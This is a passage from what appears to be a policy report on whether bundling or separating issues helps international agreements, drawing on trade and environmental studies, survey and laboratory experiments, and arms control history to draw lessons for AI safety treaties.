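Governments also add issues to win support at home. American negotiators have put environmental and labour clauses into trade agreements since the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of the 1990s, partly to win over sceptical groups. Boram Lee studied why this worked with only some of them. Lee's data cover 32 environmental organisations and ten sets of negotiations or trade measures from 2002 to 2023, with one observation per organisation, year and agreement.

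Lee argues that campaigners support a linked deal when they think they can get it enforced. Ties to international organisations help because these bodies collect evidence of violations and give campaigners another place to apply pressure. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted probability that an organisation took a supportive position was 5.7 percent with no such ties, about 7 percent with five ties (roughly the average number), and 50.5 percent with 55 ties, the maximum in the data. Few organisations have close to 55 ties, so the difference is small for a typical group.

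The result for opposition is weaker. The predicted probability of opposition was 8.7 percent with no ties and 2 percent with 55 ties, but the estimate lost statistical significance under another method and changed direction when Lee left out one organisation, the Sierra Club. The coding may explain part of the result for support. Lee counted precise, workable demands as support and calls for systemic reform as opposition, and groups that work with international bodies may be more used to writing precise legal demands.

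Groups were also more supportive of a deal when its environmental provisions were more enforceable. Members of a government advisory committee on trade and the environment were more supportive too, while groups with many ties to organisations in other fields were more likely to oppose deals.

A dispute over timber from Peru illustrates how outside ties can help. The United States and Peru had a trade deal with binding rules on logging. In 2012 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a conservation group, compared Peruvian inspection reports with export permits issued under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. In about a third of cases, timber exported to the United States came from a site where inspectors had found no legal logging. American officials declined to request audits that year. They did not ask Peru to verify a shipment until 2016, about a month after a CITES committee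 found that the problem was continuing. Lee acknowledges that the sequence doesn't prove pressure through CITES caused the request.

The Sierra Club had fewer ties of this kind and remained sceptical of the same trade deal. It allied with the United Steelworkers and supported duties on Indonesian paper that benefited from illegal logging. Its position suggests that adding an environmental chapter may not win over an organisation whose closest partners are unions worried about imports.

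The labour cases follow a pattern similar to the one Lee found, though Lee's statistics don't cover unions. In 2018 American and Mexican unions filed a complaint about sham collective agreements in Mexico, citing findings by the International Labour Organization (ILO). American officials later asked the ILO to observe a dispute at a General Motors plant in Silao, and the main American union federation praised the government's handling of it.

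Evidence on whether such clauses change behaviour is mixed. Bastiaens and Postnikov (2017), whom Lee cites, found that American trade agreements led partner countries to strengthen their environmental standards more quickly, which they attributed to strict enforcement. A 2024 study by LeClercq and colleagues, which Lee also cites, found that only 35 percent of the Mexican car workers studied knew about the complaints procedure in NAFTA's successor. Once they had heard of it, only about half said they would be comfortable using it. Many environmental groups had stopped using NAFTA's complaints procedure because they gained little from it.

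Ratification records are a poor test of whether adding issues affects agreement. Konken and Lee found that American and Canadian trade agreements rarely fail at ratification, because governments tend to give up earlier if they expect to lose at home. A labour clause that saved an agreement would probably have done so before there was a final text to ratify.

For AI, this suggests that unions and environmental groups will want clauses they can use. A promise to respect workers in the age of AI would give a union less to enforce than a clause that cited existing ILO conventions and let workers file complaints. Such a clause might persuade the union to lobby for the whole agreement, including the safety rules. Environmental groups could similarly use a requirement to publish each data centre's electricity and water consumption. Support from both groups would matter most where a legislature must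 approve the agreement, and much less in China.

Groups that campaign on catastrophic risk may face the same difficulty. CITES has export permits and the ILO has decades of findings on labour rights, but no international body has comparable records on dangerous training runs. These groups might reasonably doubt a testing clause in a broad package if only the frontier states could tell whether developers were following it.

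### How far the results apply to AI

Most of the positive findings involve a concrete benefit for a reluctant partner. European states offered trade to possible allies, American negotiators tied farm concessions to gains for industry, and environmental treaties included promises of money or technology for countries that would struggle to comply. These results support offering computing power to a government in return for agreeing to testing rules. They provide much less evidence about the effect of adding a paragraph on energy or inclusion to a declaration that every state could already accept.

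The benefit also has to suit the state whose cooperation is missing. In Bernauer and colleagues' data, assistance had a larger effect on ratification by the poorest countries, which suggests it would do more to win over adopting states than frontier states.

The trade and investment framework agreement is a closer match for the AI declarations. It is a statement of three to five pages that the United States signs with the aim of closer economic ties later. Konken and Lee counted 54 of these agreements, usually settled in one or two meetings, and found no failed attempt to negotiate one. They also found that the agreements had provided very little foundation for deeper ones, particularly in South Asia and the Middle East. But the United States often signed them where a deeper agreement was out of reach, so the frameworks may not be what prevented deeper agreements.

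## Experiments on bundled policies and competing concerns

Governments choose their agendas, so records of past talks can't fully separate the effect of an added issue from the reasons for adding it. Experimenters avoid this problem by adding the issue at random. They can't do that with a real treaty, so they use surveys about proposed policies and games played for small sums of money.

### Climate packages in the United States

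The Green New Deal, a set of American proposals, combined climate policy with jobs, housing and health care in the hope of attracting voters who don't think of themselves as environmentalists. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes tested this strategy on 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019 for *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020). They showed each person pairs of randomly generated climate packages and asked which package in each pair the person preferred. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each item changes the chance that people choose a package.

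| Item in the package | Change in support (percentage points) | Effect on Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Support fell |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Support fell |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear change |
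| Energy bills up $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 | Support fell |
| Energy bills up $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 | Support fell |

If the effects simply add up, a job guarantee and affordable housing together gain 23 points, enough to offset the larger rise in energy bills. But packages that cost the government $500 billion a year were 9 points less popular than those that cost $100 billion, so a job guarantee that raised the cost by that much would gain only 3 points overall.

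The split between parties matters for treaties because the US Senate must approve them by a two-thirds vote, which usually requires votes from both parties. Adding government-run health insurance raised average support by increasing it among Democrats, but it lowered support among Republicans. A similar addition to an AI treaty could make the treaty more popular overall but lose the Senate votes it needs.

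In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that bundling did not increase support for climate policies. In 2021 they randomly divided 2,521 American adults into five groups. One group rated four climate policies on their own, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity requirement, and the others rated the same policies with something added. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), adding infrastructure spending or economic redistribution made no significant difference. Adding a social justice measure lowered average support by 0.05, and adding a pause on new environmental regulations lowered it by 0.08. These changes are fairly small, since neighbouring answers on the scale were 0.33 apart.

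The pause on regulations, which was meant to appeal to conservatives, lowered support by about 0.12 among liberals and didn't raise it significantly in any conservative group. Support also fell by 0.07 among people who called themselves somewhat conservative. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed from 0.27 to 0.13, but only because liberals liked the package less. The social justice measures lowered support among conservatives without raising it among liberals. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like.

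The two studies' results may differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Bergquist and colleagues made people choose between two climate packages, with no option to reject both. People could pick the package with a job guarantee without changing their mind about climate policy, whether they already supported climate action or opposed both packages. Marshall and colleagues asked whether people supported a package, which is closer to the choice a legislature faces when it votes on a treaty. The added policies also differed, since the redistribution group saw one of four measures, such as a tax increase for households earning over $400,000, and only some of these resembled the items in the earlier study.

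### Whether one worry crowds out another

Many critics say that warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with participants from the United States and Britain. They presented the risks of AI in different ways and measured how participants' concerns changed. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, concern about current problems remained high even after people read dramatic warnings. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes gave the sample size as 10,800 and wrote that participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of distant disasters. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't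 be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the claim that talking about extinction makes people forget about discrimination or unemployment. However, critics of agenda widening fear the reverse, that discussing jobs and energy will draw attention away from catastrophic risk. The experiments didn't test this, because they looked only at the effect of warnings about catastrophe. They also measured the opinions of individuals, who can easily worry about two dangers at once, whereas negotiators have to divide limited time between issues.

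Talking about present harms may get more public attention than warning of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, unstable relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp.

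People can be concerned about AI without supporting a particular rule. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI may want retraining or unemployment benefits and have no opinion about limits on training frontier models. To help a safety agreement, campaigners would have to turn that concern into support for the safety provisions, and a rise in general concern doesn't show that they can.

### What the public wants from AI rules

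No published experiment appears to vary which issues an international AI agreement bundles together. The closest is a conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, they asked people to choose between paired proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied at the national or international level.

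People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over industry and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI used in the workplace or policing.

The results are less encouraging in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for catastrophic risk. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. The preference for safety was strong in the United States, but in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain all preferred international regulation, so public support for an international agreement seems strongest in countries with less AI development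 to restrain.

Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between safety and innovation, whereas supporters of a wide agenda want to offer both. The proposals also didn't specify which countries would join or how the rules would be enforced. A more direct test would start with a treaty on testing frontier models, randomly add compute access, a labour clause or both, and vary whether China and the United States had signed. Researchers could see whether Americans who support a testing treaty would still support it if it also sent computing power abroad.

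### Linking a public good to trade in the laboratory

Laboratory games, unlike surveys, can test whether people keep linked commitments. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, put German students in groups of five. In each round, a player could keep 5 tokens or give every member of the group, including themselves, 2 tokens each. Each contribution therefore cost the player 3 tokens but benefited the group. Players also earned tokens from trade with one another.

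In the linked version of the game, contributors and non-contributors earned nothing from trading with each other. The table gives one player's earnings when trade was worth little.

| Number of other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not linked, player contributes | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Not linked, player keeps the tokens | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Linked, player contributes | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
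| Linked, player keeps the tokens | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Without the link, a player always earns 3 more by keeping the tokens. With it, a player earns more by contributing only if all four other players contribute, and a player who contributes alone earns 2. When Barrett and Dannenberg tripled the value of trade, a player earned more by contributing if at least three others did.

After five rounds without a link, the groups voted on whether to link the games for the next five rounds, and they voted again every five rounds. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to impose the link on everyone, and nobody had to contribute. The other rule worked more like a treaty with a minimum number of members. It required three votes out of five when trade was valuable and four when it wasn't, and anyone who voted for the link had to contribute until the next vote. The next table shows the results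 in the final five rounds for the 20 groups in each version.

| Value of trade | Rule for linking | Groups that linked | Contribution rate with link | Contribution rate without link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | One vote | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| High | Three votes, binding | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| Low | One vote | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| Low | Four votes, binding | 75% | 100% | 25% |

Groups with the link contributed far more, but they had chosen to link, so they may already have been more cooperative. The binding rule also guaranteed most of the contributions in its rows. The comparison between voting rules is more reliable because the players didn't choose their rule.

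When trade was worth little and one vote was enough to link the games, all 20 groups linked them at the first opportunity. Their contribution rate rose from 46 to 58 percent, but their average earnings fell from 11.3 to 10.8 tokens because they lost trade. Under the four-vote rule, only 8 of the 20 groups linked the games at first, but those 8 earned the maximum of 14 tokens. By the end, 15 groups had linked them. Groups that failed to coordinate under the one-vote rule rarely recovered. When trade was valuable, average earnings under the two rules did not differ significantly.

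This favours including a threshold in any AI agreement that makes compute access depend on safety testing, so that the link takes effect only once enough states have joined to put those outside at a disadvantage. Counting votes was enough in the experiment because the players were identical. The threshold in an AI agreement would also need to account for which states had joined, perhaps by requiring members to control a certain share of the world's advanced chips.

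### When punishment spreads from one game to another

In theory, states that cooperate easily on one issue can support a harder commitment by threatening to end that cooperation. *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with pairs of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each game, two players earned 135 points each if both cooperated and 60 each if both cheated. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 216 in the hard game and 144 in the easy one. Some of the 436 students played both games with the same partner, and others had a different partner in each.

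The chance of another round served as *δ*, the weight on the future in the earlier models. Cooperation in the hard game alone required a chance of at least 0.52. Players who threatened to end cooperation in both games needed a chance of only 0.38. At a chance of 0.5, having one partner for both games should therefore have made full cooperation possible.

Laferrière and colleagues found that having a single partner for both games did not raise average cooperation, because players with one partner more often cooperated in both games but also more often cheated in both. These players did link the games, as the theory assumes. In a second experiment, 128 students played the hard game first and learned the result before playing the easy one. Among students with the same partner in both games, the rate of cooperation in the easy game was 52 points higher when cooperation in the hard game had succeeded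 than when it had not. Among those with different partners, the difference was 11 points. Having one partner again did not change overall cooperation, although the theory predicted an even larger benefit this time.

Linking two issues has a drawback that the models leave out, which is that a failure on one ruins cooperation on the other. Nobody cheats in the models' successful agreements, so the threat to end cooperation on both issues is never carried out. Real players sometimes cheat or expect to be cheated. If the United States and China linked an existing agreement on incident reporting to new limits on training, a dispute over the limits might end the reporting as well. That risk might be worth taking for a large gain in safety, but the two governments would have good reason to keep a valuable reporting agreement separate.

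Other experiments have been more favourable to linkage. *The effect of issue linkage on cooperation in bilateral conflicts* compares playing two prisoner's dilemmas one after the other with choosing a combined plan for both. Players who chose a combined plan could see what each combination would earn them, such as cooperating in one game and cheating in the other. They cooperated more and cheated each other less, even when one side gained more from the link. This suggests that a package may work better when negotiators can see its total value. *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier experiments on firms and other players who meet in several markets or games. Several supported the idea that such contact increases cooperation, but one found no effect and another found a negative one.

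### From respondents and players to negotiators

Public support is only one influence on whether a government signs or ratifies an agreement. Marshall and colleagues pointed out that legislators often bundle policies to win one another's votes, whatever the public thinks. For example, the US Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate law, included provisions that benefited oil and gas producers because its supporters needed the votes of moderate Democrats such as Senator Joe Manchin. An addition that doesn't change public support in a survey can therefore still decide a close vote. Domestic interest groups that lobby for one part of a package can have a similar effect.

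Negotiators' preferences may also differ from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Diplomats and ministers are probably closer to this group than to the average respondent. Voters in the United States can punish a senator who ignores them, but Chinese leaders face no competitive national election.

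Laboratory players know exactly what each choice will earn, and a bad decision costs them a few cents. They have no allies to reassure and no rival whose gains might threaten their security. They also make every decision themselves. A government might threaten to cut off chip exports if another state broke its promise to test AI models, but its trade ministry might not want to lose the sales and its foreign ministry might want to protect the wider relationship. The punishment might never happen, which would make linking the two issues less dangerous than in the laboratory but also less useful as a deterrent.

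## The arms control record: packages and separated treaties

Arms control negotiators have been combining and separating issues for a century, with much more at stake than players in laboratory experiments. Historians can use a negotiation's letters, minutes and drafts to see whether it progressed when governments added or removed an issue. They can also find offers that never reached the final text.

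This method is weak because people choose the cases knowing how they ended. The two best-known separations in arms control both led to treaties, which may be why they are well known. Leaders, budgets and weapons also changed while the talks went on, so a treaty that came after a separation may have had other causes. Some separated talks failed. In 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on troop cuts in central Europe, apart from the wider conference on European security that was meeting at the same time. The Vienna talks ended in 1989 without an agreement.

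### Biological weapons without chemical ones

Biological weapons first came under international law as an addition to another agenda. In 1925 diplomats in Geneva were drafting a ban on the use of poison gas in war when Poland suggested including bacteriological weapons, and the Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of both. After the Second World War, governments tried and failed to ban possession of the two together.

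In August 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons before chemical ones, and in July 1969 it submitted a draft treaty. A U.S. Department of State history of the convention gives both sides' arguments. The United States supported Britain because armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars and many states kept them to deter an attack. Those states would want reliable proof that others had disarmed, and the United States saw no reason to delay a biological ban until someone worked out how to provide it. The Soviet Union replied that the Geneva Protocol had treated the two together, and warned that a separate convention might intensify the chemical arms race. According to the NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, many neutral and non-aligned states also opposed the separation.

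On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies reversed their position and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. Just over four months later, the two superpowers presented identical texts. The UN General Assembly approved the convention in December by 110 votes to none, and it opened for signature in April 1972. The deadlock had lasted more than two and a half years, so the speed of the last stage suggests that the link to chemical weapons had been the main obstacle, though the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 may have helped too.

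The final text was weaker than the British draft. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in November 1971 that the British draft had expressly banned the use of biological weapons and let states take complaints about their use to the UN Secretary-General (Hansard). He called the new draft "the best available compromise in the circumstances". The *Financial Times* had reported in August that Britain refused to sponsor it, according to a document list in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*.

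The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing, and Russia admitted this only in 1992. Governments later tried to negotiate a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in August 2001 (Mathews 2022, *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol*). A working group was still discussing verification in 2026. In September, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that the group had five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations in seven areas, and that states remained divided over access to biological materials and technology.

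It isn't clear that separation caused this weakness. Biological weapons are hard to verify under any treaty, because a small laboratory can make them with equipment also used to make vaccines. The Soviet Union had also resisted intrusive inspections in other arms talks. But separation may have made it easier to agree to a treaty without inspections. Chemical weapons mattered more to armies, so states would probably have refused to sign a joint treaty without a serious inspection system, and parts of that system might have covered biological weapons.

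The states that wanted to keep biological and chemical weapons together received a promise, in Article IX of the biological convention, that negotiations on chemical weapons would continue in good faith. The chemical convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological one, and Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran in the meantime. The chemical convention was much stronger and set up a permanent organisation to inspect factories and stockpiles. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law, observes in an introduction written for the UN that the entire biological convention is barely half as long as one article of the chemical one. Separating the issues therefore led to an early but weak treaty on biological weapons and a late but strong one on chemical weapons. China, which took no part in the talks, had called the biological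 convention a "sham" because it left out chemical weapons.

The issues also became linked again within the United States. Nixon sent the convention to the Senate in August 1972, but a committee would not advance it before settling a dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol covered herbicides and riot-control agents. The Senate did not approve the convention until December 1974.

### The missiles that left the Reykjavik package

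In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), long-range strategic weapons and missile defences. INF were land-based missiles that threatened Europe and parts of Asia. The missile defences included President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles with weapons based in space.

Moscow changed its mind several times about whether to settle INF separately from other issues. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), an American diplomat recalls that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, seemed to have separated INF before he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. At the summit he linked it to the other issues again. The two leaders came close to agreeing on sweeping cuts, but Reagan would not accept the limits on SDI that Gorbachev demanded, and they left without an agreement. Days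 later a Soviet spokesman insisted that "we cannot divide this package", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*.

The Soviet leadership divided the package four months later. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, shows why. In early February 1987, a group of prominent Americans visiting Moscow told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev that the package would prevent any progress. On 25 February, Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, urged him in a memorandum to split it up. His reasons were mostly political. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, and the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would look bad in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day. According to minutes the Archive published, Politburo member Yegor Ligachev said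 that if they cut medium-range missiles at once, "our defense will not be weaker as a result".

The announcement of 28 February cited repeated American promises that a separate INF agreement would "pose no problem", according to the text reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. Reagan told reporters on 3 March that the decision "removes a serious obstacle", according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1987). The American negotiators began presenting a draft treaty the next day.

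Removing that obstacle left about a dozen others, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Obstacles to Missile Pact Remain*. Gorbachev gave way on several, agreeing to include shorter-range missiles, among them 239 new Okas that the Soviets thought fell outside the treaty's limits, and to give up the missiles in Asia he had wanted to keep. Edward Rowny, who advised Reagan on arms control, recalled that Soviet negotiators tried to bring missile defence back into the talks that autumn, and that 36 issues were still open in late October. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December.

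| | Intermediate-range missiles destroyed | Shorter-range missiles destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

Unlike the biological convention, the INF Treaty combined deep commitments with strong verification. In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place, and they were surprised when the Soviet side accepted. A separated treaty can therefore be demanding if both governments want it to be. The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

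The Soviet position changed repeatedly, which makes this better evidence than a single separation would be. The talks stalled when Moscow tied INF to missile defence and progressed when it untied them. The same happened with strategic weapons, which the February announcement had left tied to a ban on weapons in space. Gorbachev hoped to sign a treaty halving them in 1988, but the two countries signed one only in 1991, after Moscow had dropped that link too. Even so, Gorbachev was willing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as his opponent, so he might have reached an agreement another way. Moscow also gave up little by dropping the link, since the United States never built SDI as Reagan had described it.

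### What each side received in the NPT and at Helsinki

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the most widely joined arms control package. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV gives them a right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires all members to share it, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The UN General Assembly had asked in 1965 for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between the two groups, and states without nuclear weapons pressed for both articles during the talks.

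The treaty defines what the states without nuclear weapons gave up much more precisely than what they received. Inspectors can check whether a country has diverted uranium from a reactor, but Article VI has no timetable, and states can disagree for decades about what counts as good faith. The states without nuclear weapons also had to meet their obligations from the day they joined, while disarmament was to come later.

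Almost every country has nevertheless joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four now have nuclear weapons, bringing the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. It's hard to tell how much the two promises contributed to the treaty's success, because a government that fears its neighbours' bombs gains from mutual restraint even if nobody shares nuclear technology with it and no nuclear power disarms. Access to technology lost some of its value as a reward for members in 2008, when the main exporting countries exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with states outside the treaty.

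Thirty-five states from Europe and North America settled a still wider range of issues under a consensus rule in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. They sorted the issues into groups called baskets.

| Basket | Main contents | Who wanted it most |
|---|---|---|
| First: security | Respect for existing frontiers and for human rights; advance notice of large military exercises | The Soviet Union for the frontiers; Western and neutral states for the rest |
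| Second: economics and science | Trade, technology and the environment | The Soviet Union and its allies |
| Third: humanitarian issues | Family reunions, travel and access to information | Western European states |

The Soviet Union had sought a conference since the 1950s to confirm the borders left by the Second World War. Western delegations refused to conclude the talks without the humanitarian provisions, and Leonid Brezhnev, who wanted a summit to sign the result, accepted them. Each side made a concession it thought minor and got something it could not have got alone. West Germany also secured a sentence allowing states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement, so the text fixed the borders less firmly than Moscow had wanted.

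The Soviet government broke many of the humanitarian promises almost at once. But the Final Act gave dissidents an official text to quote, and citizens in Moscow set up a group in 1976 to report violations. The police arrested its leader, Yuri Orlov, the following year. Western governments raised such cases at the follow-up meetings the Final Act had created. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the end of communist rule. Still, the episode shows that a vague, non-binding promise can become more useful than its signatories expected if someone has regular chances to ask about it.

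### How unmet promises returned at NPT conferences

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The treaty also required them to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage over the five that had them. In 1995 the members agreed to extend it indefinitely as part of a package that included principles on disarmament and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The states without nuclear weapons thereby gave up one of their few ways to punish a broken promise.

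The nuclear powers agreed to 13 practical steps towards disarmament at the 2000 NPT conference, including keeping the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002. The 2005 conference then failed, partly because American officials would not treat the 2000 commitments as a starting point. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but mostly through deals between Washington and Moscow and decisions each made alone. Many states decided that the NPT would never deliver disarmament, and in 2017 they negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

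The past three NPT review conferences ended without an agreed text. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the dispute behind each one.

| Conference | Main dispute |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States opposed a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant |
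| 2026 | The United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence about Iran |

The 2015 failure stemmed directly from the 1995 package, since Arab states were still asking for the zone they had been promised in exchange for a permanent treaty. The two later failures had more to do with current wars. In 2026, diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York on a text that had shrunk to eight pages. Paragraph 15 stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward. He also cited difficulties with other sections, but called the Iran paragraph "a very important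 reason".

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they can't ignore them. This is close to a case for a narrower agenda. But members agreed on final texts covering disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses in 2000 and 2010, when the agenda was just as wide. Breadth alone therefore can't explain the later failures, which also reflect worsening relations between the governments. In an interview with Chernenko (2026), *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, Russia's chief delegate, Andrei Belousov, blamed American and Israeli actions. The disagreements also extend well beyond Iran, and six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions in all three of the treaty's main areas.

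Governments disagree about how much it matters when a conference ends without an agreed text. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", while the Russian foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The treaty's obligations and inspections continue without a text, but members lose their main opportunity to add new commitments and a reason to trust the old ones.

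### Arms talks as a reward for good behaviour

Two weeks after taking office in 1969, President Nixon wrote to his secretaries of state and defence about how to deal with the Soviet Union. In the letter, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, he argued that confrontation in one place and cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". He wanted the timing of talks on strategic weapons to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations over Vietnam, and he wanted to keep the option of holding no talks. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told journalists that arms control might otherwise become a "safety valve" that made political conflicts safer to pursue.

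Nixon soon denied that progress on one issue was "a condition" of progress on the other. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, while the Vietnam War continued. In May 1972, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow that month to sign the first SALT agreements, although applying his own rule to him would have meant cancelling the summit.

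A narrower link within the talks, between limits on defensive and offensive weapons, worked much better. Garrity and Mahan document it in *Nixon and Arms Control* using secret White House recordings. The Soviet Union wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which would have left it free to keep adding offensive missiles. Nixon and Kissinger refused to limit American defences unless Moscow also froze part of its missile force. Kissinger made the offer privately to the Soviet ambassador in January 1971, and the two governments announced the outline of a deal in May. The talks produced a permanent treaty on ABM systems and a five-year freeze on certain offensive forces.

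Nixon's leverage depended on Moscow believing that the United States would otherwise build its own ABM system, Safeguard, so he lobbied senators to keep funding it. The deal did not ban putting several warheads on one missile, because Nixon and Kissinger had rejected such a ban. Both countries went on to add thousands of warheads without adding missiles.

Linkage can also force a weaker partner into a deal it dislikes. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) examines how Nixon got Japan to restrict its textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. His administration refused to link security and trade when dealing with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, although it had similar leverage. Musgrave argues that presidents link issues when it helps them politically, and that their power to resist linkage may matter more than their power to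 impose it. However, Japan depended on American protection, unlike the Soviet Union.

The wider kind of linkage returned with the second SALT treaty, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty. He still thought ratification was in the country's interest, but said the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time" (White House, 1980). The Senate never voted on the treaty.

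The treaty was already failing before the invasion, which may have ended its chances of ratification. Rowny, who opposed it, recalled that it had about 55 supporters in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds it needed, and had been "dead in the water for several months". The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* says more cautiously that its chances had "further eroded". Both countries nevertheless stayed broadly within its main limits until 1986, when Reagan abandoned them. They could do so without ratification because each still gained from the other's restraint. Refusing to ratify did not get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, where they stayed until 1989.

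### Deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 member states, succeeded the committees that negotiated the NPT and the biological convention. It negotiated the chemical convention but has not completed a treaty since the mid-1990s. It works by consensus, which members need even to adopt a programme of work for the year.

Four subjects have dominated the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament: nuclear disarmament, a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, weapons in space, and guarantees that nuclear powers won't attack states without nuclear weapons. Western states mostly wanted to start with the ban on bomb material, while many non-aligned states gave priority to disarmament. Around 2000, China would not agree to negotiate on bomb material unless the conference also negotiated on space weapons. The United States refused to negotiate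 on space weapons, so the conference held no negotiations on any of the four subjects.

In May 2009 the conference did agree on a programme covering all four, with full negotiations only on bomb material. Pakistan then blocked work from starting because it feared that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stockpile. It wanted the treaty to cover existing material as well. Splitting up the agenda would not have resolved this, because Pakistan objected to the treaty itself.

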